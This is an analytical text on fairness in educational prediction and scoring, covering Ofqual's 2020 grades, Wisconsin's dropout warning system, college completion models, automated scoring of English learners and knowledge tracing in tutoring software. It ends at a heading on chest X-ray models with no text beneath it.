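Students received the model's grades on 13 August 2020. Later that month the government gave way, and each student got the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. As a result, at least 13.9% of A-level grades were A*s, nearly twice the share in 2019.

This removed the limit that a school's past results had placed on its students, but also made grades much less comparable with those of earlier years. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports Ofqual's finding that teachers' grades at GCSE and A-level were about half a grade higher on average than results in earlier years. Two-thirds of students had at least one A-level grade raised. Most relationships between grades and the characteristics of students and schools stayed stable.

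Ofqual also found that the calculated grades would have stayed closer to the usual differences between groups than the final grades did, according to Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020). The changes were small under either system. This supports Ofqual's claim that the model did not systematically penalise poorer students, but anyone who thinks the usual differences are unjust would find matching them a strange measure of success.

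*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) examined which students were affected by differences between the teachers' grades and the calculated ones. Ofqual's summary of the study concluded that the 2020 process treated students from poorer families fairly. These assessments came from or through Ofqual, the regulator that had designed the model. They mainly concern groups and cannot show how many individuals got the grade they would have earned.

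The final grades also had the problem Ofqual had set out to solve. A student with a cautious teacher could still get a lower grade than an equally good student with an optimistic one.

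## Predicting which students will drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used more than 40 features to predict whether a student would finish high school on time, whereas Ofqual's model used almost nothing about each student except their place in a ranking. DEWS wrongly labelled Black and Hispanic students as unlikely to graduate on time more often than white students. This seems to conflict with another finding, that it ranked non-white students too low on the list for help.

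### How the Wisconsin system worked

About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the United States. But in 2022 the rate was 94% for white students, 82% for Hispanic students and 71% for Black students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). In 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, cut that money along with much other school funding, so the department turned to software and began piloting DEWS in 2012.

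The features included attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test scores from the previous year. The models also used race, sex, family income and facts about the school, such as its size. Every year the department trained new models for each grade by empirical risk minimisation, using the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was therefore trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

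The model predicted whether a student would graduate within four years of starting high school, so a student who needed a fifth year counted the same as one who left. Each student got a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error that was usually about three points. The department's page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives 78.5 as the cut-off. A student was high-risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, and low-risk if the score minus the margin was above it. With a three-point margin, high risk meant a score below 75.5 and low risk a score above 81.5. About 11% of students were high-risk and 6% were moderate.

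Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with green, yellow or red beside each name. The department advised schools to look at the high-risk students first, but it did not prescribe what to do for those students or systematically record what the schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" the superintendent Sara Croney told The Markup. The department's guide for schools did not mention that race, sex and eligibility for subsidised lunches were important inputs.

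### Two meanings of a false alarm

The Markup found that when DEWS predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The label was still roughly three times as good as chance at finding students who would not graduate, because about 90% of students picked at random would have graduated.

The Markup also reported that the system was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. "Wrong more often" could refer to the share of students labeled high-risk who go on to graduate, or to the share of graduates who had been labeled high-risk, which is the false positive rate. The second meaning is more likely because the first conflicts with the largest study of the system.

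For that study, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, obtained the state's records for about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The system therefore sorted students fairly well. But its scores were too pessimistic for everyone, and more so for white students. Among white students with a score of about 35, 80% graduated. Non-white students with the same 80% graduation rate had scores of about 60. (The department had told schools that a score of 60 meant that similar students had graduated 60% of the time.)

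At any given score, white students were more likely to graduate than non-white students, so a high-risk label was more often wrong for white students with that score. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would also have reached white students before equally at-risk non-white students. A school that looked only at the colours would have treated scores of 35 and 60 alike, since both were red.

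The false positive rate can still be much higher for Black students, because it depends heavily on base rates. The graduation rates in the three risk categories imply that DEWS labeled about half of the students who did not graduate on time as high risk. If it did so for half of these students in every group, and 30% of its high-risk labels in every group were correct, Chouldechova's formula gives these false positive rates.

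| Group | Did not graduate on time | Graduates with a high-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 26% |
| Black | 29% | 48% |

Base rates alone would produce a gap of about 40 percentage points between Black and white students, and 18 points between Hispanic and white students. These figures depend on the share of non-graduates the system caught. If it caught only a third, as the statewide graduation rate of 90% would imply, the gaps would be 27 and 12 points. A Black–white gap much above 40 points would need another cause, such as worse data on Black students.

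The difference in calibration does not explain the 40-point gap, because it would narrow it. If 25% of the high-risk labels were correct for white students and 35% for Black students, the gap would shrink to 28 points. But the gap is not harmless just because base rates explain it. In the table, nearly half of the Black students who were going to graduate on time would have had a red mark beside their names.

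The Wisconsin evidence shows unequal errors but lacks the comparison needed to show amplification. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the system widened the gaps in graduation.

### Whether the label helped students graduate

A high-risk label was supposed to bring help that kept the student in school. To test whether it did, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A student with a score of 75.4 was labelled high-risk and one with 75.6 moderate, although their chances of graduating were almost the same. If the label led schools to give effective help, students just below the cut-off should graduate at a clearly higher rate than those just above it.

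The researchers found a jump of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6) among 1,888 students within one point of the line. The estimated effect of moving from low to moderate risk was smaller, at 2.2 points, and also uncertain. They included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so the uncertainty is not due to schools that never looked at the scores.

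The published results are compatible with DEWS having no effect on graduation rates for high-risk students, but also with a gain of 10 points, which would be a great success for a school program. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had "no effect" on these rates, but the results don't establish that. A study would need about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

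The estimate combines any benefit from tutoring or counselling with any harm from stigma, and the state's records cannot separate the two. It also applies only to students near the cut-off, so a student with a score of 30 might have gained either more or less from help.

Trials of other early warning systems have been only slightly encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 federal trial in 73 schools, about half of which were randomly assigned to adopt such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials tested predictions and help together, so the weak results could be due to poor predictions, poor help or schools' difficulty putting the system into practice.

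### How much individual prediction adds

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything available about each student, and another only on facts about the student's school, district and community, such as average test scores and local income. Among about 40,000 students who were not in the training data, they compared the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. Of the students picked by the individual model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model.

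The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If extra help raises a student's chance of graduating by five points, the gain is the same whether that chance starts at 61% or 68%. Help is wasted only on students who are almost certain to graduate without it, and neither model selects those students.

This argument assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so. Of every 100 students picked, 39 would fail to graduate without help if the program used the individual model, compared with 32 if it used the school-level model. The program would then enable about five of the 100 to graduate with the individual model and four with the school-level model, so individual scores would make it about a fifth more effective. The regression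 estimates are too imprecise to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

School-level targeting also misses struggling students at successful schools. One in ten of the test students fell outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But school-level targeting is cheap, doesn't label individual children, and suits schoolwide remedies such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts, and over two-thirds of the students at those five were Black or Hispanic. Sending money to such schools would resemble the plan the department proposed in 2011, before it built DEWS.

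The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, declined to answer The Markup's questions about DEWS but sent a statement saying, "No, the data analysis isn't racist. It's math that reflects our systems." She added that the state needed such tools because of racism in the education system. Swetz was claiming that DEWS reproduces existing inequality. That may be true of the gap in average scores, but it does not address the complaint about unequal errors. After The Markup sent its findings, Swetz replied that its reporters fundamentally misunderstood the system, but she did not explain how.

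The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, along with those of a similar system for college and career readiness. It told districts to rely on local data while it evaluated the future of both systems. The notice was still on the department's page in August 2026.

### Predicting who will finish college

Colleges use similar models to decide whom to admit, advise or support. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) tested how such models treat different racial groups, using a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. For those who had attended a four-year college, the models predicted whether each would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school.

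The models used 27 common predictors, including grades, family background and features of the high school. Gándara and colleagues tried four standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, which combine many decision trees. They repeated the analysis on 30 random splits of the data into training and test sets. All four methods were about equally accurate, averaging 77%. The table gives results for the random forest.

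| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 73% | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| Predicted to earn a degree | 89% | 84% | 61% | 60% |
| Among those who earned one, predicted to fail | 6% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Among those who did not, predicted to succeed | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% |

The first two rows show amplification in the strict sense, although the researchers do not present it that way. The gap between white and Black students grew from 16 points in the data to 24 in the predictions, and the gap between white and Hispanic students from 8 to 23. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions is a likely cause, as in the example of the advanced class.

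The last two rows show that the random forest's mistakes about Black and Hispanic students were more often pessimistic than its mistakes about white and Asian students. Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but that is true only in this sense. Combining the degree rates with the error rates gives an overall accuracy of about 73% for white students, 75% for Black students and 76% for Hispanic students.

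The researchers then tried four corrections:

- *Reweighting* gave successful students from disadvantaged groups more influence during training. It made little difference, which suggests that a shortage of such students in the data was not the main problem.
- A *disparate impact remover* altered other features, such as native language, so that they revealed less about race. It reduced the gaps, most noticeably for Black students.
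- *Exponentiated gradient reduction* built a fairness limit into training. It worked best overall and narrowed the gaps on every measure.
- A *meta-classifier*, a second model that adjusts the first one's predictions, narrowed the gaps in errors but not the gap in predicted success. Its results also varied more from one split of the data to another.

None of the four methods eliminated the gaps. The first three lowered accuracy by only one or two points, while the meta-classifier raised it by 10 to 17. A gain that large is surprising, because restricting a model normally lowers its accuracy. Other researchers should replicate the result before a college relies on it.

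### When a false alarm helps and when it harms

Suppose a college offers tutoring to every student the model predicts will not earn a degree. Among Black students who would have earned a degree anyway, 19% would get tutoring they did not need, which matters less than missing a student who will not finish. Among students who will not finish, the model misses 73% of Asian students and 65% of white students, but only 33% of Black students and 28% of Hispanic students, so Asian and white students who need tutoring are more likely to go without it.

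If an adviser uses the same predictions to steer students away from demanding courses, 19 of every 100 successful Black students lose an opportunity they could have used, compared with 12 of every 100 successful white students. If the college uses the predictions in admissions, it might reject these students. Gándara and colleagues also argue that biased predictions could direct more support to disadvantaged students or exclude them, depending on how colleges use the predictions. A college that buys a score for tutoring should therefore forbid its use for course advice or admissions.

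Wisconsin had no such separation. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student whom DEWS wrongly flagged could be removed from ordinary lessons.

An offer of help can still do harm if it comes with a label. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), the Wisconsin student Maurice Newton objects that calling students "high risk" discourages those who are struggling. Another student in the article, Mia Townsend, describes a school counselor who would not recommend advanced courses after a difficult year. Newton and Townsend's parents encouraged her, and she took two and enjoyed both. She does not blame DEWS for the counselor's advice, but a red mark could easily make such advice more common.

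Some university advising software has used race as a predictor, so two students with identical grades could get different risk scores. Removing race seems to reduce accuracy very little. Gándara and colleagues cite research by Bird and colleagues at Virginia's community colleges, where leaving out details such as race changed the models' performance by less than 1%. Removing race also does little to reduce racial gaps in the predictions. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec found at a large research university that these gaps largely persisted with or without race and similar details, and that including those details made dropout predictions modestly fairer.

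Wisconsin's department defended its use of demographic data as a way to compare each student with the most similar past students. That is a reasonable statistical aim, but the data adds little if the other features already contain most of the information. Many students would object to the practice regardless of its effect on accuracy. Newton and Townsend were shocked to learn that the state had used race to predict their futures.

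### Federal rules in the United States

In September 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, cited the Wisconsin system as an example in a civil rights report. The group argued that existing laws should protect students from racial discrimination but were failing to, according to García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*.

On 19 November 2024, the US Education Department's Office for Civil Rights published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave schools and colleges 21 examples of AI use that might break laws against discrimination by race, sex or disability. President Biden's executive order on AI had required such guidance, as the law firm LCW explains in *U.S. Department of Education Issues Guidance on Preventing Discriminatory Use of AI* (2024). K-12 Dive reported that the examples were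 illustrative and would not decide the outcome of any investigation.

The Trump administration has now withdrawn that guidance (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). The Education Department rescinded it on 3 December 2026 along with 117 other documents, calling them "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). The guidance explained existing law without adding to it, so its withdrawal does not change whether discrimination by software is legal. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still forbids schools that receive federal money to discriminate by race, color or national origin.

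An earlier change probably matters more. In July 2026 the department announced that it would remove the "disparate impact" provisions from its Title VI rules, as Ma (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*. Under those provisions, a policy could count as discriminatory if it disproportionately harmed one group, even unintentionally. A family could have used unequal false positive rates as evidence in a complaint. The department now requires proof of intentional discrimination, which is hard to provide when a model's designers only trained it to minimise average error.

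The Trump administration has threatened to punish schools for any consideration of race in their policies, according to *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026). A district could therefore attract federal action for including race in a dropout score, or for setting a separate cut-off for each racial group to equalise the errors. A score that leaves race out but makes the same unequal errors across groups would be much less likely to attract such action.

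## Scoring and tutoring from past student answers

The college models that Gándara and colleagues tested widened racial gaps, probably because a cut-off turned probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Software that marks written answers can also widen a gap when its training data contains very few good answers from one group. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using eighth-graders' answers from the California Science Test. They compared English learners, whom the state classes as still learning the language, with fluent speakers.

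Students answer each question in a few words or sentences, and human raters score each answer 0, 1 or 2. These scores are the labels.

### Why a small group has little influence on training

With n₁ answers from English learners and n₂ from fluent speakers, out of n in total, the average error that empirical risk minimisation tries to reduce is

(n₁/n) × R₁ + (n₂/n) × R₂

where R₁ and R₂ are the average errors on each group's answers. Training changes the model in many small steps, and each group's influence on a step is proportional to its share of the answers. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers in the California data. On the median question, raters gave the top score to fewer than 4% of those. A set of 1,000 training answers would therefore include only about five top-scoring answers from English learners, and a model that marked all five too low would lose just half a percentage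 point of accuracy.

This does harm because good answers look different in the two groups, so what the model learns from fluent speakers may not carry over to English learners. A student who writes "heat go from hot thing to cold thing" has the right idea, but in words that few top-scoring answers contain. Wang and colleagues argue that the model learns to treat fluent phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge. They found that a simple classifier, shown one answer from each group that raters had given the same score, would pick out the English learner's about 80% of the time.

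### Two sources of amplification

The study measures amplification as the growth in the gap between the groups' top-score rates, which is twice the value of Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure. For each group, let t be the share of students to whom raters gave the top score and m the share to whom the model gives it. FP is the share who get a top score from the model but not from the raters, and FN is the share whose top score the model misses. Both are shares of the whole group, unlike the false positive and false negative rates. For each group,

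m = t + FP − FN

Subtracting the gap in the raters' scores from the gap in the model's scores gives

(m₂ − m₁) − (t₂ − t₁) = (FP₂ − FP₁) + (FN₁ − FN₂)

The first bracket is the extra undeserved top scores that go to fluent speakers. The second is the extra top scores that English learners miss out on. An example with invented numbers shows how they combine.

| Per 1,000 students | Fluent speakers | English learners |
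|---|---|---|
| Top scores from raters | 200 | 40 |
| Undeserved top scores from the model | 25 | 5 |
| Top scores the model misses | 20 | 12 |
| Top scores from the model | 205 | 33 |

The gap grows from 160 students to 172, or by 1.2 percentage points. The first bracket adds 20 students and the second subtracts 8. The model misses 30% of the English learners who deserve a top score and only 10% of the fluent speakers who do, but the second bracket is still negative because so few English learners deserve one.

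Wang and colleagues expect both brackets to be positive when one group's good answers are scarce. As the example shows, the second need not be positive, and much of the amplification could come from scoring fluent speakers too high. Wang and colleagues report the total for each question but not the two parts, so we can't tell from their results which kind of error contributes more.

### Amplification on five science questions

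The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, including about 30,000 from English learners. They set aside 70% of the answers for training but used only 1% of those, to imitate a question with little data. That left roughly 1,400 training answers per question, about 210 of them from English learners. Between 5 and 26 of the English learners' answers would have had the top score. They trained BERT, an early language model, on these answers ten times per question, using a different random seed each time.

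When scoring real students' answers, the model amplified the existing gap on all five questions. The increases were all statistically significant and ranged from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the existing gap. They are small, but raters had given the top score to only about 2% to 12% of English learners on these questions, so a drop of even one percentage point in that rate would affect a sizeable share of the strongest English learners.

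The researchers created the scarcity by discarding 99% of their training data, because questions with few answers to begin with have too few top-scoring answers from English learners for testing. Many of the test's smaller questions have only about 200 answers from English learners, and on about 60% of those questions, ten or fewer of these answers earned the top score. A normal split would leave three or fewer top-scoring answers for testing, so a developer working with such a question could have this problem and be unable to measure it.

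### Adding synthetic answers

The remedy, called BRIDGE, creates more top-scoring answers in the style of English learners. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrites the scientific content of a fluent speaker's top-scoring answer in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model, trained to distinguish real answers from synthetic ones, then discards the rewritten answers that look synthetic. The researchers added 20 of the remaining answers, labelled as top-scoring, to each training set.

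They compared this with adding 20 copies of existing answers, 20 paraphrases or 20 real answers they had set aside. The table shows amplification in percentage points.

| Question | Nothing added | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
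| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

On average across the five questions, BRIDGE cut amplification by 44% and real answers by 24%, while copies and paraphrases made little difference. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The improvement from BRIDGE was clear on questions 1 and 5 but could have been due to chance on question 3. Filtering mattered most on question 3, where the unfiltered synthetic answers lowered amplification only from 0.73 to 0.71.

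BRIDGE did not reduce amplification on question 4. Amplification rose slightly, well within the variation between training runs, but real answers did no better. A shortage of top-scoring answers may therefore not have been the main cause of amplification on that question, or 20 more answers may have been too few.

Wang and colleagues take the result on question 1 as a sign that the model no longer marks down strong English learners. The total cannot show this, because undeserved top scores for some English learners would cancel out missed top scores for others. Synthetic answers could cause undeserved top scores, since they teach the model to associate the style of English learners with high marks. Checking false positives and false negatives separately for each group would show whether this happened.

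The method also relies on the raters having judged only the science. If they marked English learners down for their language, an English learner's answer with a score of 1 might contain better science than a fluent speaker's answer with the same score. BRIDGE would then bring the model's score gap between the two groups closer to the raters' gap, which would be too wide.

### The same test with more data

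Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), including several of the BRIDGE researchers, reached a more reassuring conclusion using the same California test. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, they trained BERT on 21 questions and found that it did not significantly widen the gap in average scores when the training data had the natural mix of students.

The size of the data explains part of the difference. On six questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, the median gap was 0.539 points in the raters' scores and 0.543 in the model's. English learners made up about the same share of the training data as in the BRIDGE study, so they had about the same weight in the average error. Their low weight therefore cannot fully explain amplification. With thousands of examples from English learners, a model can learn both styles even if one group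 supplies only 15% of the data.

For questions with about 1,000 English learners, the finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the model did not widen the gap. There were only five such questions, and with five pairs of gaps the statistical test that Guo and colleagues used cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so it would have found no significant difference even if the model had widened the gap on every question. The median gap rose from 0.329 to 0.345, an increase of 0.016 points. In the BRIDGE study, the gap in average scores grew by a similar amount, 0.014 points on average.

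On the ten questions with the smallest samples, about 200 English learners each, the model trained on the natural mix did not widen the gap. Hall and colleagues also found little amplification with very small training sets. Training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the median gap from 0.490 to 0.373, and training on English learners alone narrowed it to 0.143. But the model trained only on English learners had a median accuracy of 54%, compared with 76% for the one trained on the natural mix. Guo and colleagues could not tell whether the gaps narrowed because English learners were scored more fairly or because fluent speakers were scored lower (levelling down).

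### Essays marked by large language models

Large language models can mark essays after training on a few hundred scored examples, or on none. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, after adapting it with 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The model then marked 12,100 new essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, and the model's band matched the human one 78% of the time.

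Within every band, the model scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian languages. On a 0-to-5 scale, the difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The last column below shows how far each group's scores were from the average for their band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Essays used in training | High-band essays the model placed correctly | Offset within bands |
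|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26 | 86% | +0.55 |
| French | 23 | 79% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 52 | 75% | +0.11 |
| Chinese | 83 | 58% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 56 | 58% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 50 | 52% | −0.34 |

The model made unequal errors and almost certainly amplified the gap between German and Japanese speakers. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays and 17% of Japanese speakers' essays in the high band. The accuracy figures imply that the model put at most 14% of the Japanese speakers' essays there. It also misplaced 150 medium-band essays by German speakers, and the gap widened if it moved at least 62 of them up. Across all languages, it moved 73% of misplaced medium-band essays up.

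Under-representation does not explain this pattern. Chinese speakers wrote more of the training essays than any other group in the test, yet the model scored them low. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of essays, but their scores were offset in opposite directions. Adding essays from the low-scoring groups, as BRIDGE does for English learners, might therefore not help.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that should not affect the score, or the European writers may really have been better within each band, since the high band covers scores from 4.0 to 5.0. The share of essays in each band allows a rough check of the second explanation. If scores in each region follow a normal distribution, uneven clustering within bands would create gaps of only about 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15 points in the low, medium and high bands. Random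 rater errors would widen these gaps, because an essay from a stronger group is more likely to be in its band because a rater marked it too harshly. Real differences in quality therefore probably explain only part of the gap. Comparing the raters' original scores with the model's would settle the question, but the public data omit the raters' scores.

First language is a poor proxy for race, and there is less evidence on race. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examines gender and first language in PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of about 26,000 American school essays. The collection also records race, so researchers could run a similar test by race. According to *Content vs. Form* (2026), 45% of the writers are White, 25% Hispanic and 19% Black.

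### When language is part of the skill

A developer has to decide what a score should measure before deciding whether a gap in scores is unfair. A low score for poor grammar can be correct on TOEFL, which measures how well people write English, but the same penalty would be an error on the California test, which measures science.

Many school subjects fall between the two, because students have to explain ideas in words. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) used 116 answers by ninth-graders in Hamburg to a question about two astronauts whose radio fails and who can hear each other only when their helmets touch. A physics education expert had rated each answer's physics from 0 to 2 and, separately, its vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling.

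Feser and Tschisgale then had 11 automated systems score the physics. All 11 were more likely to underrate it when the language was weaker, although the pattern was statistically significant in only five. Each one-point drop in language quality multiplied the odds of underrating by 1.3 to 3.9. Two of the systems were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded. These two were given instructions for scoring the physics but were not trained on the students' answers, so a shortage of training examples from this test cannot explain their errors.

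Earlier studies found the same bias in science teachers, so a teacher checking the software would miss the mistakes they both make. Feser and Tschisgale suggest sending answers with weak language to a teacher, with a reminder to judge the physics separately, but nobody has shown that the reminder works.

Separating the two skills inside a language model may also be difficult. Using essays from a Taiwanese English test, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, identified patterns of internal activity in 25 small language models that were linked to grammar, vocabulary and other scoring criteria. They then strengthened one pattern at a time. When an essay had weak grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern changed its score by only about 2% more than strengthening an unrelated pattern did. These models had no training in following instructions, so a newer model might separate the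 criteria better. Still, a developer who tells a model to ignore grammar should test whether it does, for example by correcting the grammar in an answer and scoring it again.

Another option is to measure a model's harshness and correct for it. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found that open-weight models marked grammar and writing conventions more harshly than human raters did. On about 6,500 essays by English learners, even the best model averaged 0.66 points below the raters on a scale of 1 to 5. Kucia and colleagues propose estimating this gap from a small set of human-marked essays and adding it to the model's scores. That would correct the average, but if the model is harshest on essays with the most language errors, adding the same amount to every score would still leave those essays with scores that are too low.

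### Tutoring software and the pace of learning

Tutoring software uses past answers to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. Knowledge tracing estimates from a student's right and wrong answers whether they have mastered the skill. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. It uses four numbers: the chance that the student knew the skill at the start, the chance T of learning it at each question, the chance G of guessing correctly without knowing it, and the chance S of slipping up despite knowing it.

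If L is the current estimate that the student knows the skill, the software updates it after each answer.

- After a correct answer, L becomes L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G].
- After a wrong answer, L becomes LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)].
- The software then adds (1 − L)T, for the chance that the student has just learned the skill.

Practice usually ends when L passes 95%.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow and fast learners who differed only in their chance of learning the skill at each question, which was 5% for slow learners and 30% for fast learners. They fitted one model to an equal mix of both, and it estimated this chance at 9.6%. The update rule gives these estimates for a student who answers every question correctly.

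| Correct answers in a row | Shared model | Model for slow learners | Model for fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 66% | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 89% | 55% | 94% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 99% |

The shared model ends practice after four correct answers. A slow learner has only an 84% chance of having mastered the skill by then, and the correct model would require a fifth answer.

In the full simulation, 5.5% of slow learners finished practice without the skill, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. This gap would not show up in the overall failure rate, which averages 2.9% across both types and is within the 5% that the cut-off allows. Over 20 separate skills, a slow learner would miss 1.1 on average and a fast learner 0.06, and later lessons may depend on the missed skills.

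The table compares this with other rules. "Extra questions" are those that students answered after they had already learned the skill.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Extra questions, slow and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 and 5.1 |
| Separate models | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 and 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 and 4.4 |
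| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 and 9.8 |

Separate models nearly close the gap, partly because more fast learners stop too early. Requiring five correct answers in a row helps both types of learner but roughly doubles the unnecessary practice. All these rules are much fairer than giving everyone the same number of questions. A fixed amount of practice would have to include about 46 unnecessary questions per student to get the gap as low as the shared model does.

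Separate models for slow and fast learners work only if the software makes the right assumptions about how students learn. In a second simulation, students improved gradually instead of switching from not knowing to knowing. When the shared model declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. With separate models, the chances were 45% and 56%, so the gap stayed at 11 points. A method that assumed gradual learning and estimated each student's pace brought both groups to about 95%. But when Doroudi and Brunskill tried it on the original all-or-nothing learners, it gave each slow learner about 19 extra questions.

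### What newer tutoring models have changed

Studies of real students have mostly compared how accurately the software predicts their next answers. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker found that Bayesian knowledge tracing was almost equally accurate across demographic groups on an American platform. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied 8,549 users of mathematics software. The predictions were equally accurate on average for weaker and stronger readers, but not on some individual skills.

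Newer systems replace the four numbers with neural networks that use a student's whole sequence of answers. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks on 15.9 million mathematics answers from Eedi, a learning platform. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of success to a question answered correctly than to one answered wrongly. All four were 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate for pupils whose families qualified for free school meals or similar support.

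The most accurate model, AKT, had the largest gap. Its overall accuracy was 80.7%, compared with about 76% for the others, because it also estimates the difficulty of each question. When the researchers removed that feature, the extra accuracy and the extra gap both disappeared. Dang and colleagues measured unequal errors, though they say that AKT "amplifies bias". Poorer pupils almost certainly got better predictions from AKT too, since overall accuracy rose by at least four points while the gap grew by only half a point. Returning to an older model, which the researchers list as an option after a failed audit, would therefore be levelling down, narrowing the gap by making predictions worse for both groups.

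Two standard fixes did not narrow the gap. One gave each combination of group and result equal weight in training, and the other penalised the model when a second network could infer a pupil's group from its internal activity. On a separate set of Open University records, the second fix nearly eliminated the gap between men and women in AKT, but cut AKT's accuracy from 84% to 71%. In those records, the gap between men and women was significant when a "correct" answer meant a mark of at least 40 or 70, but not when it meant at least 60.

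Such audits are harder when information is missing, and 71% of the Eedi pupils had no record of family disadvantage. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, describe a method that infers likely groups from the data when they weren't recorded. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* addresses a different inequality, between students with short records and those with long ones.

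These accuracy figures don't measure whether slow learners get enough practice. A network that uses a student's whole history could adjust to that student's pace, but Dang and colleagues did not test when their models would end practice. A platform can check whether students have practiced enough by asking them another question after it declares mastery and comparing the results by pace and by group. Doroudi and Brunskill report that Khan Academy made a similar comparison in 2011. Even after ten correct answers in a row, students who had taken longer to reach that streak were more likely to get the next question wrong.

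## Missed diagnoses in chest X-ray models

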